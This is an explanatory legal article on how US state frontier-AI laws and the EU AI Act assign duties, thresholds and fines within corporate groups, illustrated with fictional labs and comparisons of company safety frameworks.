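A charter or contract binds only the companies that accepted it, but a statute can bind a parent or investor that never agreed to it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws for companies that train the most capable AI models. Under these laws, the wider corporate group matters for a few purposes, mainly for deciding whether a developer is large. The duties fall on the company that trains or sells the model.

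### California's $500 million line

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or started to. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The act uses "affiliate" in the usual sense, which requires control.

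Suppose Lantern, the fictional laboratory that Calder owns, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Lantern earned $300 million last year, and Calder earned $300 million from other businesses. Neither amount exceeds the revenue threshold alone, but the combined $600 million does, so Lantern is a large frontier developer. If Calder were an investor without control, its revenue would not count and Lantern would stay below the threshold.

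Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also publish a frontier AI framework describing how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about them. The act's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers, so Calder's revenue determines whether California can fine Lantern under the act.

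Calder has none of these duties because it has not trained a frontier model. The maximum penalty is $1 million, regardless of the parent's wealth or revenue.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with the framework it publishes, and the state attorney general can sue if it does not. If Lantern's framework required outside tests before any training run above a certain size, skipping them would violate the law. But Lantern may change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

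The act also improves on company law in the case of Forge, the second laboratory that Calder set up next door. Once Forge starts training with more than 10^26 operations, it is a frontier developer, and the group's revenue makes it a large one, so it must write its own framework. But each developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, so Forge can adopt weaker ones than Lantern and does not have to wait for Lantern's testers.

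The act has a gap where a developer shares an unreleased model with its owner or investor. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. Sharing a model mainly so that the third party can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. OpenAI could therefore give Microsoft an unfinished model to work on without publishing anything at that point. The act also leaves open whether a parent is a third party or an internal user.

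SB 53 also does not determine who pays for an accident. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the law works through policies and reporting and creates no downstream liability for developers. An injured person who wanted to sue Calder would still have to rely on the ordinary law on parent companies.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes their thresholds as "materially identical" to California's, so Lantern and Calder would together exceed them in all three states. Moving the laboratory to Texas would not exempt it, because the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations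 on Frontier AI Systems* explains.

New York's original test, described in Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single model and more than $100 million in total. In March 2026 the governor signed an amendment that replaced this test with one based on group revenue. As a result, a start-up that has spent $2 billion on computing but sold nothing is no longer a large developer, even if an investor like Google has put billions of dollars into it, unless Google controls it. A laboratory that spends little on computing but belongs to a group with high revenue now counts as a large developer, which it did not before.

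The New York and Illinois laws, unlike SB 53, also define a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert. If Calder's and Lantern's engineers trained a model together, an attorney general could argue that the two companies were a single developer and that both owed the duties. The argument would be weaker against a parent that only supplied money. Although the argument is untested, this definition is the closest any of the three laws comes to treating a group as one company.

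Both states will also ask developers who owns them. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large frontier developer to file an ownership statement with the state. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns 5% or more, or did in the previous five years. If the company is publicly traded, it need only list owners of 50% or more. OpenAI would therefore have to list Microsoft, while Anthropic, which is now publicly traded, would not have to list Amazon or Google. Anthropic's securities filings already disclose Amazon's and Google's stakes.

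From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly audit of the developer's compliance. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, so an investor cannot be the auditor. The auditor has no right to inspect what a parent or investor does with its own models.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
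| Whose revenue counts | The developer's and its affiliates' | Same | Same |
| Who owes the duties | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Who can sue for it | The attorney general | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Must the developer report its owners? | No | Yes | Yes |
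| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |

### The provider under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. A provider develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, so a company does not become a provider just by owning shares in one.

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) explain the definition of a provider with examples. If one company commissions a model from another and then sells it, the company that commissioned it is the provider. Microsoft would therefore be the provider of a model it ordered from OpenAI and sold as its own. If Microsoft builds an existing OpenAI model into its office software, OpenAI remains the provider of the model, and Microsoft is responsible only for the product around it. However, if a developer's licence clearly excludes the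 EU, a company that sells a product containing the model there becomes the model's provider.

All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed that threshold.

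The EU's training-compute threshold is a tenth of the American states' threshold. The main training run for Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 took an estimated 5 × 10^25 operations, which is between the two. If Microsoft sells the model in the EU, it must meet the duties for models with systemic risk. In California, that run alone would not make Microsoft a frontier developer, although any later training counts towards the total.

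### An investor that trains a licensed model further

An investor with a licence may continue training the developer's model. The AI Act does not specify when this makes the investor a provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat the use of more than a third of the original training compute as an indication of such a change.

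If OpenAI trained a model with 6 × 10^26 operations and Microsoft trained it further, Microsoft would become a provider once it used more than a third of the original amount, or 2 × 10^26 operations. If Microsoft did not know the original figure and could not estimate it, the threshold for a model of this class would be a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. In this example, a company with a good estimate can do 60 times as much training before it becomes a provider, which favours a close partner over an ordinary customer.

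The American states have no such test. California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power a person "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that only Microsoft's own training counts. The definition could be read more broadly, because the compute for a frontier model includes the original training run as well as later changes. But if the original run counted toward the total of everyone who modified the model, a business that tuned it only slightly would also be a frontier developer, and legislators probably did not intend that.

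| Microsoft's further training, in operations | Provider in the EU, if it knows the original figure? | Provider in the EU, if it can't know or estimate it? | Frontier developer in the three states, counting only its own training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | No | Yes | No |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An investor could try to stay below the EU's threshold by modifying a model in stages. If Microsoft used 10^26 operations on the model in each of three years, no single stage would reach a third of the original model's training compute, but the total would. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines do not settle whether such stages are counted together. The guidelines do emphasise responsibility over a model's whole life cycle, which favours counting them together.

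Who counts as having modified a model may also depend on who controls its weights. If a customer tunes a model through OpenAI's interface and OpenAI keeps the weights, the Commission may treat OpenAI as the modifier. Microsoft's licence covers the weights of models for sale, so Microsoft could not easily claim that OpenAI made its modifications.

Once Microsoft is a provider, it has to document only its own changes to the model. Its duties for systemic risk are broader. The modified model counts as having systemic risk because the original did, so Microsoft must notify the European Commission and assess the risks itself. It can't just refer the Commission to OpenAI's tests. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines,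 so a company that ignores the one-third test risks a fine.

### Whose turnover sets the fine

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine these providers, demand documents, access models and require corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission's online version of *Article 101* caps fines at €15 million or 3% of a provider's "annual total worldwide turnover", whichever is higher.

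It is unclear whether this means the provider's own turnover or its whole group's. If Lantern has a turnover of €1 billion and the group has €100 billion, the maximum fine is €30 million on the first reading and €3 billion on the second. The wording of Article 101 supports the first reading, since it refers to the turnover of providers. The act's general article on fines, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII* reproduces, refers instead to an "undertaking", a term the legislators could have used in Article 101 but did not. In EU competition law, an undertaking is an economic unit, which can include a parent that decides how its subsidiary behaves.

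Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* nevertheless says that fines under the act are based on group turnover. This reading suits the rule's purpose better, because otherwise a rich group could put its models in a subsidiary with little revenue and never risk a fine of more than €15 million. The EU's courts have not yet had to choose between the two readings.

Neither reading includes the turnover of investors without control, so Microsoft's would not count towards a fine on OpenAI, nor Amazon's towards one on Anthropic. The group reading only makes the fine larger, because Article 101 allows the Commission to fine providers and does not create a separate duty for a parent to supervise its subsidiary.

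### The investors' own safety frameworks

Microsoft, Google and Amazon also build models, so these laws can apply to them directly. Each had a safety framework before any state required one. All three, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, had promised at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one.

The companies revise these documents often, but the 2025 versions are close enough in date to compare. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* date from February 2025. OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* in April, Anthropic its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in May, and Google DeepMind its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September.

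| Company | Main dangers with thresholds in 2025 | What it promised at a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Safeguards before release, and during development at the highest level |
| Microsoft, its investor | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, advanced autonomy | Reduce the risk, or pause development and deployment |
| Anthropic | Weapons of mass destruction, automated AI research | Stronger security and limits on use |
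| Amazon, its investor | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, automated AI research | No release without adequate safeguards |
| Google, its investor | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research | A review of the safety case before release |

The investors' written safety frameworks were not clearly weaker than those of the developers they fund. Microsoft's promise to pause development was stronger than much of what OpenAI had promised, and Google had a threshold for manipulation when Anthropic did not. The companies differ more in who inside them can enforce the framework. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, and Anthropic's trustees elect most of its board. At Microsoft, Google and Amazon, an ordinary board oversees the managers who want to sell a model.

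Similar wording can also lead to different decisions, because each company designs its own tests and judges its own results.

One of the frameworks, OpenAI's 2025 version, allowed the company to relax its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and also developed its own AI, could in principle have triggered that provision by releasing such a system, and so weakened OpenAI's commitments.

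None of the laws described here holds one company responsible for another's voluntary promises. California, New York and Illinois penalize a large developer for failing to comply with "its own" framework, so none of them could penalize Google for violating Anthropic's. The EU's duties come from the act itself, and each provider owes them for its own models.

An investor could change this by making the same promise itself. If Amazon wrote into its framework that Nova models would meet Anthropic's thresholds, and Amazon was a large frontier developer, California could enforce that promise against Amazon under SB 53. The promise would last only until Amazon revised the framework. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so some federal contracts would override the promise.

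### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies based on characteristics of the company itself, instead of whether one of its models passed a compute threshold, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their main example of a trigger is annual spending on AI research and development, at a level such as $1 billion. The rules would cover how the company manages risk across all of its work.

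They argue that training compute is a poor guide to danger, particularly now that models gain ability from reasoning for longer after training. Microsoft describes MAI-Base-2 as a very strong model, yet its main training run fell well below the states' threshold, which supports their argument. A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Crowell & Moring cite a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and many of those will be well behind the best.

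Their second argument concerns risks that do not belong to any one model. A company may protect its model weights badly, ignore warnings from its staff, or let unreleased systems run its research. Banking regulators have long supervised large banks as whole institutions for similar reasons, since approving each loan would not show whether the bank was sound.

Under the proposal, the law could also treat Calder and everything it controls as one entity and require one safety framework for the whole group, so Calder could no longer run a strict laboratory beside a lax one. The state laws already combine a test for the model with a test for the company, but they use the group's revenue only to measure size and do not otherwise treat the group as one entity.

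The most serious objection to a spending trigger is that a small company may build something dangerous. Training methods keep improving, so in a few years a laboratory that spends $100 million may match what once cost $1 billion, and the trigger would miss it. The trigger could also cover a carmaker that spends $1 billion a year on self-driving software but poses none of the risks the law addresses. Legislators could reduce both errors by keeping a second trigger based on what a model can do, but this would bring back some of the difficulty of measuring models.

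A corporate group could also disguise its spending by booking its chips as general cloud equipment, or by dividing its research among subsidiaries that each stay under the limit. An affiliate rule like California's would cover the subsidiaries, but not a partnership in which one company pays for the computing and another does the research, unless one controls the other. The law could count money and computing from large investors towards the developer's spending, which would bring more start-ups under regulation. To impose duties on the investors as well, legislators would have to decide how much influence, short of control, should trigger those duties.
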